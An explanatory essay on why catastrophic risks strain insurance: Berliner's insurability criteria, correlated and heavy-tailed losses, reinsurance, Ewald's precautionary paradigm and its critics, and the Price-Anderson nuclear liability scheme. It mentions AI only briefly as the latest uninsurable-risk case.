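# The limits of insurance for catastrophic risk and what they imply for AI

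## When a risk can be insured

Insurance is a contract in which a policyholder pays an insurer a fixed premium to take over the cost of a possible loss. Most people know it from insuring a house or a car, but it also covers ships, factories and the professional mistakes of doctors and lawyers, many of whom could not risk practising without it. However, insurers have at various times refused, capped or withdrawn cover for nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks, pandemic closures and large cyber attacks, and governments then had to settle who would pay. AI is the latest case. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some insurers were selling cover for AI failures while others were excluding them from their policies.

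### Premiums, pools and reserves

Under an ordinary household policy, the insurer promises to pay any loss that fits the description in the contract, up to a maximum called the policy limit. Exclusions remove named causes of loss from the cover, so a house policy will usually pay for damage from fire but not from war. The policyholder bears the first part of each claim, called the deductible. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) divides the premium into expected claims, a loading for years in which claims exceed that expectation, a loading for the possibility that the expectation is wrong, and an allowance for expenses.

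Insurance works by pooling, which means combining many separate risks so that total claims become predictable. The practice is very old. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) cites a Talmudic reference to donkey drivers who insured one another on caravan. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company, saw something close to a paradox in his trade, because insurers take on uncertainties and have to create stability from them.

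Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance in any year of a $1 million loss, and one house burning down doesn't affect the chance that another does. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, which would cost $100 million. The standard deviation, or typical variation from year to year, is about $10 million, and the total stays below $130 million in all but a few years in a thousand. Each policyholder can therefore exchange a small chance of ruin for an annual premium of little more than $10,000. With only 100 policies, the insurer would expect one claim a year, give or take one, so its costs would be too unpredictable to plan for.

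### Berliner's nine criteria

A risk is insurable to the degree that it meets the conditions under which an insurer can offer cover at a price buyers will pay. Berliner set out those conditions in a 1982 book, *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and the literature still uses his list, though writers sometimes count its criteria differently. Leung and colleagues give eight, omitting legal restrictions, and then compress them to six. Biener and Eling give nine, as do Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*. In both, the first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society.

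1. Randomness: losses must happen independently of one another, and the insurer must be able to estimate how likely they are.
2. Maximum possible loss: the largest single event must not threaten the insurer's solvency.
3. Average loss per event: this must be moderate.
4. Loss exposure: Berliner required losses to occur often. Biener and Eling ask for a large number of policies instead, since very frequent losses cost so much to process that the premium outgrows the benefit.
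5. Information asymmetry: the policyholder must not know, or control, too much that the insurer cannot see.
6. Premium: it must cover the insurer's costs, including an adequate return on capital, and buyers must be able to afford it.
7. Cover limits: they must be low enough to protect the insurer and high enough to leave a policy worth having.
8. Public policy: the cover must fit society's values, which rules out policies that would reward crime.
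9. Legal restrictions: the law must allow the cover, and must be stable enough for an insurer to rely on it.

Few real policies satisfy all nine criteria perfectly. The textbook chapter *Ideal Requisites for Insurability* mentions that Lloyd's of London has insured Bruce Springsteen's voice, although there is no pool of similar voices. When a risk falls short on a criterion, insurers usually raise the price or lower the limit, and they refuse cover only when it falls much further short. Catastrophes are hard to insure because they fall short on several of the actuarial criteria at once, and these shortfalls raise the price.

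### Ten thousand claims at once

The same 10,000 houses could instead stand on one stretch of coast, where a single storm with a 1% yearly chance would destroy them all. The losses would then be correlated, meaning that they strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause. Expected claims would still be $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the other.

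To be sure it can pay, the insurer needs access to about $10 billion every year. Whoever supplies that money could invest it elsewhere, so they expect a return for keeping it available. At an illustrative 8% a year, the reserve costs about $800 million annually. Adding the expected claims of about $100 million brings the premium to roughly $900 million, which is nine times the expected loss, or $90,000 a house. This multiple equals 1 + (cost of capital ÷ annual probability of the event), so it rises as the event gets rarer, reaching 81 for a one-in-1,000-year storm.

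Even a weak correlation between policies can make total claims much less predictable. If the correlation between any two of the 10,000 policies is just 0.01, the standard deviation of total claims rises from about $10 million to about $100 million, as large as the expected claims.

*Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley 2024) describes the standard theory, in which an insurer maximises profit subject to surviving. The insurer holds enough capital to keep the chance of a larger payout below a fixed level. For each new contract, it charges at least the expected loss plus the cost of the extra capital the contract requires. The same house therefore costs more to insure with a company that already covers its neighbours.

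As a shortcut, catastrophe reinsurers often price cover at the expected loss plus a load proportional to the standard deviation. The actuarial paper *Risk Loads for Insurers* gives an example in which this makes a rarer, larger loss more expensive to insure than a smaller one with the same expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $1,000. Their standard deviations are $9,950 and $31,607, so a load of 0.5% of the standard deviation gives prices of $1,050 and $1,158.

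The survival rule can ignore a disaster that is rarer than its threshold, however large the losses. Bradley touches on this flaw when he observes that the threshold is independent of the absolute losses at stake. Suppose the insurer or its regulator accepts a one-in-200 chance of ruin each year, and the storm on the coast is a one-in-300-year event. The rule then requires no capital for the storm. The insurer can sell cover at close to the expected loss, which is sometimes why catastrophe cover is cheap, but it will go bankrupt if the storm hits.

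### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer with too many houses on one coast can pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The reinsurer treats the whole coast as one large policy and pools it with earthquakes, floods and storms elsewhere. Suppose it covers 100 independent events, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. On average one happens each year, and more than four happen in only about one year in 300. A $40 billion fund would cover the losses in all the other years, whereas insuring each event separately would take $1 trillion. The reinsurer expects to pay out $10 billion a year, so it needs another $30 billion in capital. At the same 8% return on that capital, it can charge about $12.4 billion in total, which is a quarter above the expected loss, compared with about nine times the expected loss for one event insured alone.

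Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors hand over the principal at the start, and it sits in safe assets in a separate account. If a defined event happens during the life of the bond, such as a hurricane above a stated strength, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise the investors get it back, having earned interest well above the safe rate. Because the cash is already set aside, the insurer does not depend on the investors being solvent after the disaster.

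The market's capacity is the amount of loss that insurers and reinsurers together are willing and able to cover. In 2025, brokers estimated that the world's reinsurers had somewhat more than $700 billion in capital, a figure that usually includes the more than $50 billion in outstanding catastrophe bonds. Bradley cites $343 billion of insured and uninsured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide in 2022. Reinsurers' capital is large compared with the losses from any one hurricane, but it backs all the world's reinsurance contracts at the same time.

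Berliner thought that spreading risk could reduce uncertainty but never remove it. The number of risk carriers is limited, and at some point another round of sharing costs more than it gains. The example of the 100 events also assumes that the events are unrelated. When every region suffers losses in the same year, as can happen in a pandemic, the reinsurer is in the same position as the company whose insured houses are all on one coast.

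### Heavy tails

The worst possible loss on a house is roughly known in advance. Losses from earthquakes, reactor accidents and cyber attacks vary over many orders of magnitude and often have a heavy tail, which means that the rare largest events account for much or all of the expected cost.

The usual model is the Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rare. With α = 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. With α = 1 it is ten times less likely, and with α = 0.7 only about five times.

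Dividing losses into tenfold bands shows how α affects the average. When α is 2, losses between $10 million and $100 million add a tenth as much to the expected loss as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and the contributions keep shrinking at that rate, so the total is finite. When α is 1, every band adds as much as the one below it, and when α is 0.7, every band adds about twice as much. The expected loss is infinite for any α of 1 or less, so an insurer cannot base a premium on it.

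Infinite-mean models often fit the record of losses better, even though the money in the world is finite and no actual loss can be infinite. Cutting the models off at some maximum can give varying or misleading answers (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). The same survey collects estimates of α from the literature, which range from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, are around 0.7 for some wind catastrophes, and are between 0.6 and 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses.

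These estimates are uncertain. Statisticians typically estimate the tail index from the top 1% to 5% of observations, which for rare disasters is very few events, and the most common method can mislead when the data do not follow a clean power law. Findings on cyber losses have also changed. In 2015 Biener and colleagues examined 994 incidents, found a lighter tail than in firms' other operational losses, and judged the maximum possible loss manageable. The estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 come from papers that Eling, one of the 2015 study's three authors, wrote in 2019 and 2020 with Wirfs and with other co-authors. An estimate of 0.7 is more useful as a warning against trusting the historical average than as a measurement of the tail.

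*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that when independent losses all follow the same Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, any weighted average of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. Someone who joins such a pool and pays a share of everyone's losses is therefore more likely to pay more than $10 million, and more than $100 million, than someone who stays out.

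Two policies are enough to show why. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million and α is 1, so that one policyholder alone has a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million. If two policyholders split their combined losses equally, each pays more than $100 million only if the total exceeds $200 million. Each loss is half as likely to exceed $200 million as $100 million, but there are two of them, so the chance that at least one does is still almost exactly 1%. The total can also exceed $200 million when neither loss does, for example when the losses are $150 million and $60 million. This raises each policyholder's chance of paying more than $100 million to about 1.03%.

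That penalty is small, but it grows with the size of the pool and the weight of the tail. Far out in the tail, pooling n policies multiplies the chance of an extreme average loss by about n^(1−α). For 100 policies, that factor is about four when α = 0.7 and one hundredth when α = 2, where pooling reduces the risk as it does in ordinary insurance. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension of the theorem to independent Pareto losses that differ from one another.

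Policy limits partly solve this problem. Chen and colleagues also prove that their result cannot hold at every loss level once the mean is finite, and a limit makes the insurer's mean loss finite. If no policy pays more than M, pooling n policies still raises the chance that the average loss per policy exceeds any given level up to about M/n, and can help only above that. An insurer can therefore recover the benefit of pooling by selling a great many policies with low limits, but catastrophe cover tends to have few buyers, who want high limits. Losses beyond the limit stay with the policyholder or with those the policyholder has harmed.

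### Pricing when the models disagree

An insurer also needs probabilities, and for rare events the models that supply them conflict. Bradley's example is hurricanes in the United States. A 2007 assessment for a Florida commission used 972 models. One leading modelling firm, Risk Management Solutions, blends 13 to produce its preferred rate of landfall. The standard database for the country's Atlantic coast holds about 300 storms, a third of them major, and climate change is pushing conditions outside the range covered by those storms. Bradley uses the term "ambiguity" for this situation, in which the insurer should not have full confidence in any single probability.

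The difference can be enormous for a correlated loss. Suppose three models give yearly chances of 0.4%, 1% and 2% for the storm that threatens the 10,000 houses, and the insurer accepts a one-in-200 chance of ruin. Under the 0.4% model, the risk is below the insurer's limit, so it needs no reserve for the storm and could offer cover for a total premium of about $40 million. Under the 2% model, it needs the full reserve, and the total premium is nearly $1 billion.

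Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases. The most cautious requires the insurer to hold enough capital to survive under every model considered, which is $10 billion in the example. Dietz and Walker suggested in 2017 that insurers use a weighted average of the highest and lowest probabilities. This is almost as strict in the example, since a weight of only one tenth on the harshest model gives 0.56%, already over the threshold. Bradley objects that all these rules depend on which models are considered, and that the theory offers surprisingly little guidance on choosing them. Whoever chooses the models therefore has a large influence on the price. Bradley proposes tying pricing and reserves to the insurer's evidence and its attitude to ambiguity.

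In practice, underwriters are less formal. Studies that Bradley cites find that they charge an "ambiguity premium" for catastrophe cover, especially reinsurers, and sometimes hold back from offering cover. He finds little evidence that companies model ambiguity explicitly or have procedures for it beyond some averaging. Part of a catastrophe premium is therefore a charge for uncertainty about the risk, and better science could reduce that charge even if the hazard stayed the same.

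### Moral hazard

Berliner's fifth criterion covers two problems. Adverse selection arises when people who know they are at high risk are the keenest to buy insurance. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will bear the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the size of moral hazard depends mainly on policy limits, since more cover can induce more carelessness. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business.) Insurers try to limit carelessness with deductibles, premiums set for the individual customer, inspections, safety conditions, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. Where those efforts outweigh the carelessness, insurance reduces harm overall. Trout accepts that this does not always happen, and that insurers seeking market share have underpriced risks.

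An ordinary deductible may leave the wrong part of a catastrophic loss with the customer. Zeckhauser (1996), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, considers policyholders whose own efforts do most to prevent or limit a catastrophe. He argues that even an insurer with infinite resources should leave these customers with some of the cost when losses are high, and that they would want this because it lowers their premium.

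The advice to leave the customer exposed to the top of the loss assumes that the customer could pay for it. Many firms that could cause a catastrophe are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages a court would award and so are not deterred by them. A firm with $1 billion in assets would lose no more by causing $200 billion of harm than by causing $2 billion. Leaving it uninsured for the top of the loss leaves victims uncompensated for that part and does not make the firm more careful. A high policy limit could make it more careful, provided the insurer prices and inspects well, because the firm would then pay through its premium for harms that exceed its assets.

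### Three senses of "uninsurable"

When insurers call a risk uninsurable, they may mean only that they cannot insure it yet. Biener and colleagues found that a shortage of data on cyber risk led to high deductibles and low limits, and they suggested that insurers share their claims records or that governments require firms to report incidents. Such risks usually become insurable as insurers gain experience. But a risk may remain uninsurable if it changes faster than claims records accumulate, and Biener and colleagues warned that cyber risk can change suddenly.

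A risk can also be uninsurable by private firms. World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability* describes how the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, concluded after September 2001 that some extreme risks exceed what private solutions can carry. Governments have an advantage here even without better forecasts, because they can borrow money after a disaster and repay it from taxes over decades. Most of the $900 million premium for the houses on the coast paid for having $10 billion ready before the storm. A state doesn't need that money in advance, so it could in principle cover the coast for about the expected loss of $100 million. This is the reason for a government backstop, a commitment to pay losses above what private insurers cover. Taxpayers then carry the risk, often without a premium, and the moral hazard remains.

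There are a few risks that nobody can insure. Sharing a loss requires someone outside it who can still pay, and a state's guarantee is worth no more than the economy it can tax afterwards. Other countries could help one whose economy had collapsed, but not if their own economies had collapsed too. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to pay or to claim. Better data or a larger fund would not help with such risks, so the only useful response is to make the events less likely.

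## Ewald's account of how precaution displaces insurance

François Ewald is a French philosopher who worked as Michel Foucault's assistant and by 1997 was director of public affairs at the French federation of insurance companies. He came to insurance through workplace accidents. In the Politique Internationale interview *The worry of uncertainty*, he recalls that deadly mining accidents at Fouquières-lès-Lens and Liévin in the 1970s led people to question a way of thinking that in a sense tolerated them. His dissertation became the 1986 book *L'État providence* ("The Welfare State"), which traces the modern welfare state to insurance. Nineteenth-century judges had tried to determine who was at fault for an injury, while insurers considered how often such injuries happened and how to share the cost. In Ewald's view, social security came from applying the insurers' approach to society as a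 whole.

His essay on precaution concerns harms that do not fit this model. It appeared in French in *Le principe de précaution dans la conduite des affaires humaines*, edited by Godard (1997), and in English as *The Return of the Crafty Genius* (1999) and *The Return of Descartes's Malicious Demon* (2002). Ewald uses "precaution" to mean acting against a suspected serious and irreversible harm before science can establish or measure it. Governments had already endorsed a similar principle at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment. They declared that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in Cousy, 1996, *The Precautionary Principle*).

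### Foresight, solidarity and safety

Ewald divides the last two centuries into three paradigms. Brunet, Delvenne and Joris, in *Le principe de précaution*, call them foresight, solidarity and safety.

The age of foresight began with the French Civil Code of 1804. People had to bear the harm they suffered unless somebody else's fault had caused it. Lawmakers asked little of science. They expected people to understand the natural and social world well enough to look after themselves, and they treated a mistake as something close to a fault. People owed it to themselves to be prudent, which might include buying insurance, but nobody had to buy it. A miner who lost a leg underground got nothing unless he could show that his employer was to blame.

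This was hard to defend in industry, where machines injured some workers every year however careful everyone was. At the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries introduced special compensation schemes for accidents at work. The legal scholar Supiot (2022) describes how compulsory insurance then spread to the other serious risks workers faced: illness, old age and unemployment. Harm was now treated as a risk, with a known frequency and a cost that society could share. Governments asked scientists for statistics and for ways to prevent accidents, and assumed that the answers would be reliable. Society owed the injured compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. In his preface to Godard's volume, Marceau Long, a former head of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, counted about forty such schemes in French law, covering road accidents, compulsory vaccinations,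 natural disasters and terrorist attacks, among others.

The paradigm of safety dates from the environmental disputes of the 1970s and 1980s. It concerns harms that are serious, uncertain and often irreversible. Deprins (2008), in *Du probable à l'angoisse*, quotes Ewald's definition of the uncertain as what people can fear without being able to assess. Cause and effect may be far apart in time, as with pollution and climate change. Governments still consult science, but Ewald thinks they do so "less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates". Under this paradigm, whoever creates or permits the danger has a duty to the people it may harm, even before anyone can show that the harm will occur.

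People often confuse precaution with prevention, as Sainteny (2021) complains in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*. A speed limit is prevention, since statisticians know roughly how speed affects deaths, whereas restricting a new pesticide because of a few worrying laboratory results is precaution.

### From irreparable harm to the worst hypothesis

Ewald's case for the third paradigm can be set out in five steps.

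1. Some harms are irreparable, such as a death or the loss of a species.
2. Money does not undo these harms, so a society that promises only to compensate has failed the victims.
3. The main duty must therefore apply before the harm happens.
4. At that stage scientists may be able to say only that the harm is possible. If the effect appears decades after the cause, proof may come too late.
5. A decision-maker therefore can't dismiss a suspicion because it is unproven, and must take the worst hypothesis into account.

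The fourth step explains why the insurer's method fails. An insurer can learn from last year's claims because many similar losses keep happening soon after their causes. Ewald points out in the interview that the calculation works only for the pool. A single policyholder cannot apply it to his own case, so he will pay more than the statistical value of the risk to insure against it. When a harm is global and irreversible, society as a whole is in that policyholder's position. It cannot average over many climates because it has only one, and no outside insurer can sell it a policy.

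The contaminated blood affair shows what the fifth step could mean in court. In the 1980s French haemophiliacs contracted HIV from blood products, although heating them could inactivate the virus. In 1993 the Conseil d'État, with Long presiding, had to decide when the state's failure to act had become a fault. Long quotes the court's legal adviser, who argued that two stages lie between ignorance and certainty. In the first, evidence accumulates, and in the second, experience confirms the hypothesis well enough to act on, even though scientists cannot yet fully explain why it is true. He judged that knowledge about HIV and heating had reached the second stage by October 1984 at the latest, and the court accepted his conclusion.

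This duty is much weaker than Ewald's. The judges blamed the state for ignoring a hypothesis that practical experience had already confirmed, whereas Ewald's decision-maker has to attend to hypotheses at the first stage, and even to bare suspicions.

### The demon's return

The demon in the title comes from René Descartes's *Meditations* of 1641. Descartes wanted to find out which of his beliefs were certain, so he imagined a powerful spirit that did everything it could to deceive him, and he rejected any belief that such a spirit could have tricked him into holding. He was still sure that he existed, because even a deceived person must exist, and he later used a proof of God's goodness to dismiss the demon.

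Ewald applies Descartes's demon to decision-makers, who must imagine the worst consequence it could have hidden in an apparently harmless undertaking. Deprins credits him with changing "I think, therefore I am" to "I decide, therefore I am." Descartes was careful to confine his doubt to the search for knowledge, where it could do no damage. But a minister deciding whether to license a drug has to act, and either decision may kill people.

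Precaution, as Ewald describes it, makes people responsible for what they should have suspected as well as for what they knew. Insurers would find that hard to price. An underwriter who sells a drug company liability cover today would have to guess what a court in 2050 will think the company should have suspected. One of Berliner's criteria for an insurable risk was law stable enough for an insurer to rely on, and a duty to suspect is a very unstable legal standard. Long regarded such "development risks", which nobody could have detected when the product went on sale, as even more formidable than the risks of ordinary defective products.

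Precaution gives governments more power, because they can restrict an activity on suspicion instead of waiting for proof. It also means they can no longer defend themselves by saying that the science was unclear. When scientists cannot settle a question, somebody still has to decide it, and Ewald writes that public ethics absorbs moral obligations. Brunet and colleagues regard precaution as a strategic tool that restricts some groups and prompts others to act. They want officials to hear from potential whistleblowers and keep every suspicion open until evidence confirms or refutes it. Deprins, drawing on Ewald, warns that the hope of zero risk conceals an illusion of absolute knowledge, since only someone who knew everything could rule out every hidden harm.

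### Whether precaution replaces insurance

Ewald writes that the paradigm linked to precaution "will undoubtedly remain a paradigm of insurance", although in a new form that fits a changed culture. The slogan that precaution takes over where insurance ends therefore overstates his conclusion. Tom Baker, who replied to him in *Liability and Insurance After September 11th*, also read the essay as announcing a shift from one paradigm to another. He attributed to Ewald the view that the public supports precaution in reaction to the insurance state's failure to protect people.

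Brunet and colleagues read Ewald as saying that the three paradigms both succeed one another and compete. They think instead that all three coexist, and that the kind of uncertainty determines which one dominates. The blood cases support their view, because the Conseil d'État applied both the logic of precaution and the logic of shared risk to the same virus within about two years. In 1993 it found the state at fault for failing to take precautions. In May 1995, in three further cases, it held transfusion centres liable without fault for infected products that heating could not treat.

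Long worried about a different kind of displacement. If judges come to treat every harm as a sign that somebody failed to take precautions, liability will again depend on fault. Victims who now need only show what caused their injury would have to prove that somebody should have suspected the danger. Long called this a regression and said he would not sacrifice the principle of social risk to precaution. On this view, precaution threatens insurance well beyond catastrophes, since it could weaken no-fault compensation for ordinary injuries that insurers can easily cover.

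The precautionary principle has changed French law less than the word "paradigm" suggests. Grangé-Cabane and Laurent (2014), in *Précaution et compétitivité*, note that it entered the constitution in 2005 as part of an environmental charter, and that its detractors call it hostile to innovation. But Sainteny finds that the French wording is restrictive and that legislators and courts rarely apply it. He argues that supporters and critics both wrongly invoke it over unrelated decisions.

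### Irreparable harms that insurers cover

An irreparable harm can still be insurable. Insurers have covered death for centuries, and they can do so because they never promised to reverse the loss. Ewald says as much in the interview, where he defines risk in insurance as the monetary value attached to a potential loss, not the event itself. Even the compensation schemes that gave rise to the welfare state, his own founding example, paid for fatal accidents as well as curable injuries.

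The inference also fails in the other direction. Builders could replace every house on the coast in the earlier example, but the houses were still very expensive to insure because one storm could destroy them all.

Irreparability matters for a moral reason. A life insurance payment goes to the survivors, and nobody thinks that a factory owner may kill workers as long as their families are insured. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends the related view that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, and he bases that priority on people's autonomy rather than their welfare. His argument supports Ewald's second and third steps. But it applies to insured harms as much as uninsured ones. A society can, for example, require strict safety measures in mines and also insure every miner. The argument therefore cannot show where insurance stops.

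Ewald proposes a better candidate for the limit in the interview, where he says that "the limit of risk is uncertainty". He is following the American economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with calculable odds from uncertainties without them. Ewald adds that anything can become a risk in the insurer's sense, except events for which there are not enough data to calculate a probability. In practice the boundary is less sharp, since hurricane underwriters often respond to conflicting models by charging more instead of refusing cover. Precaution and insurance are therefore alternatives in only some cases of uncertainty. An insurer cannot offer cover when the probability is unknown, the possible loss exceeds what it could pay and the harm would affect everyone at once.

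### Sunstein's objection

Considering the worst hypothesis doesn't help us choose if every alternative has one. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein grants that precaution can work as a kind of regulatory insurance and may be worthwhile even against fairly unlikely harms. But every option carries risks, so a rule of avoiding every risk would forbid every option, including inaction. In *Precautions & nature*, he concludes that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent.

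Suppose officials suspect, without proof, that the hepatitis B vaccine causes multiple sclerosis. Ewald's decision-maker, who has to imagine the worst, should withdraw the vaccine because a demon could have hidden this harm in it. But withdrawing it would expose people to a virus that can cause fatal liver disease, so the same reasoning also requires keeping it. The Rio declaration avoids this contradiction because it says only that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

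One reply is to reserve precaution for catastrophes. *The Precautionary Principle (with application to the genetic modification of organisms)* limits it to problems of ruin, in which a whole system could fail completely. The distribution of losses must have a heavy tail, and the harm must also be systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system. No one suspects that the vaccine meets either condition, so officials can weigh its costs and benefits in the usual way.

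Ruin justifies special treatment because nobody recovers from it to enjoy later gains. If an activity carries a probability p of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.1% a year, this is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Even if an annual benefit looks well worth a one-in-1,000 risk in any single year, ruin will eventually end it. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, although people may learn to reduce it, and it doesn't provide a way to estimate p.

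The reply answers Sunstein when only one option threatens ruin, but it is less useful when both do. Someone who believes that a reactor accident and climate change could each be ruinous cannot use it to decide whether to support nuclear power. Which class an activity belongs in is also open to dispute. The same paper recommends severe limits on genetically modified organisms and treats harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood. But the tail estimates for nuclear losses that Chen and Wang collected are among the heaviest for any hazard, so the case for treating reactors more leniently must depend largely on the damage staying local.

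The decision theorist Martin Peterson made a more formal charge of incoherence in 2006, arguing that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and cannot serve as a rule for choosing between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes Peterson's proof, partly because one premise assumes that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can always exactly offset a worsening in the non-fatal ones. Someone who thinks that certain catastrophes are not comparable with ordinary losses has no reason to accept that premise. The formal dispute therefore depends on the same question as Ewald's second step, which is whether any amount of an ordinary good can make up for an irreparable harm.

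The principle would have another problem even if it were coherent. Looking back on the French debate in *On the Precautionary Principle*, Godard (2026) recalls a distortion that he and his colleagues had identified two decades earlier. The sooner officials consider a hazard, the more severe it appears and the stricter their measures become. Officials who follow the worst hypothesis would impose their strictest measures when they know least, because the worst case is most extreme at the start and research usually narrows it later.

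Godard also describes a milder argument for caution, from a 2000 paper by the economists Gollier, Jullien and Treich. They adapted a model from the theory of savings, in which people who face uncertain incomes put money aside. Their "precautionary effect" comes from the prospect of better information. If scientists will probably know in ten years whether a chemical is dangerous, a society may have reason to use less of it now, so that it can still respond if the chemical proves dangerous. This reasoning accepts Ewald's claim that doubt is a reason to act before there is proof, but doesn't require anyone to assume the worst.

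### Ewald's other writings on insurance

In 1998, a year after the French version of the precaution essay, Ewald published a far more confident text, translated as *The Values of Insurance* (Ewald, 2019). Behrent (2019), who introduces the translation, finds its confidence extraordinary. Ewald argues that insurance began at sea because merchants' capital circulated there outside the feudal ties of land, family and church. Moralists once thought that insurance encouraged recklessness, but Ewald believes the moral argument has since been settled in favour of insurance, because it teaches personal responsibility while meeting obligations to society. He ends by calling a society founded on insurance "terribly virtuous".

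The two texts are compatible if precaution is a new form of insurance, as the earlier essay states. They still differ sharply over what money can do. The 1998 text presents insurance as a moral achievement, whereas the precaution essay starts from victims whom compensation does not satisfy. Ewald's job doesn't explain the change in tone, since Godard's volume already lists him as an official of the insurers' federation.

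Ewald also wrote with the insurance executive Denis Kessler, and they called risk our way of measuring "the value of values". *Le risque, nouveau paradigme et analyseur sociétal* (2007) treats the pair as neoliberal theorists of risk. Ewald's handbook with Gollier and the lawyer Nicolas de Sadeleer, *Le principe de précaution* (2008), was more reserved about precaution. *Brève histoire du principe de précaution* quotes the handbook's warning against people who brandish the principle like a talisman, as if invoking it could protect citizens from every threat.

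In the interview, Ewald replaces his succession of ages with a continuing conflict between people who believe that data can make every risk calculable and "precautionary" thinkers who hold that human knowledge is fundamentally limited. He says the second group sees relying on risk in the technical sense as the greatest danger. He also sees the idea of risk moving from society back to the individual, which is a return towards his first paradigm rather than an advance into the third. In *Embracing Risk*, the collection that carried the 2002 version of his essay, Baker and Simon (2001) had described a similar movement, in which governments use risk to discourage people from claiming on collective funds. Ewald says he quickly distanced himself from the ideology of "loving risk", but he still regards the development of the concept of risk as an advance because of the institutions it made possible.

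## Nuclear power: capped liability and a state guarantee

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies in the United States to own nuclear reactors, but insurers would not sell them enough cover to pay for a serious accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a federal guarantee and a legal limit on liability. Most countries with nuclear power now have a similar system.

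### Why utilities would not build

Insurers could together offer $60 million of liability cover for a reactor only by forming pools in which many companies each took a small share. In *Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, approved a draft report to Congress on the history of the scheme. The draft lists the obstacles the insurers faced: the possible loss was catastrophic, nobody could predict it credibly, there were very few reactors to spread it over, and premium income would be small. Nuclear power therefore failed several of Berliner's criteria.

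In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, published the first official estimate of the damage a reactor accident could cause. Researchers at its Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a large release of radioactive material from a reactor about 30 miles from a city. In the worst case, 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would reach $7 billion. The available insurance would have covered less than 1% of that property damage. Experts thought such an accident very unlikely, but they had no accident record to calculate a probability from.

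A firm with too few assets to pay a large claim might have gone ahead anyway, but the firms that Congress hoped to attract had much more to lose. A utility would have risked its other power stations and lines on one reactor, and a manufacturer such as General Electric would have risked all its other businesses. Utilities and suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability, and General Electric's Francis McCune was among those who testified in 1957. *Senate Report 109-99* later summarised the reasoning that extraordinary liability would have made insurance prohibitively expensive and prevented nuclear power from developing.

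### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress began by channelling the cost of an accident to the company that holds the reactor's licence. Suppose a faulty valve causes a meltdown. Under ordinary law, the neighbours might sue the utility, the valve maker and the engineers who designed the plant. Each would need its own policy against the same event, which would use up the insurers' small capacity several times over. Under the Act, the licensee's policy covers anyone who is legally liable, so the neighbours can bring one claim against the licensee and the valve maker doesn't need nuclear insurance.

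In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of a major release to claim compensation by removing the need to prove fault. They must still show their injury or damage, what it cost them, and that the radiation caused it. Causation can be very hard to prove, because a cancer that appears 20 years later usually looks like any other cancer. Since 1988 victims of such a release have had three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause, however long ago the accident happened.

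The Act also requires the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability cover as the private market offers on reasonable terms. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurers and reinsurers. Its limit rose from $450 million to $500 million per site on 1 January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. Ordinary insurers exclude nuclear accidents from all their property and liability policies because the Act covers the claims. A family living beside a reactor therefore can't insure its house against a meltdown and depends on the Act's scheme for compensation.

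In 1957 the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million for a nuclear accident, on top of $60 million of private insurance. Congress capped total liability per accident at the combined $560 million, so victims had no legal right to more. The cap was 8% of the official worst-case estimate of property damage.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal guarantee with a pool that the owners of all large reactors would pay into after an accident, up to $5 million per reactor. When the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, their combined commitments reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this equalled the $560 million liability cap, so the federal guarantee for large reactors ended. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor and linked it to inflation. It is now about $158 million, plus a 5% surcharge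 if claims exceed the fund.

| Date | Private policy | Pooled layer | Federal guarantee | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion | none | $7.34 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | none | $16.3 billion |

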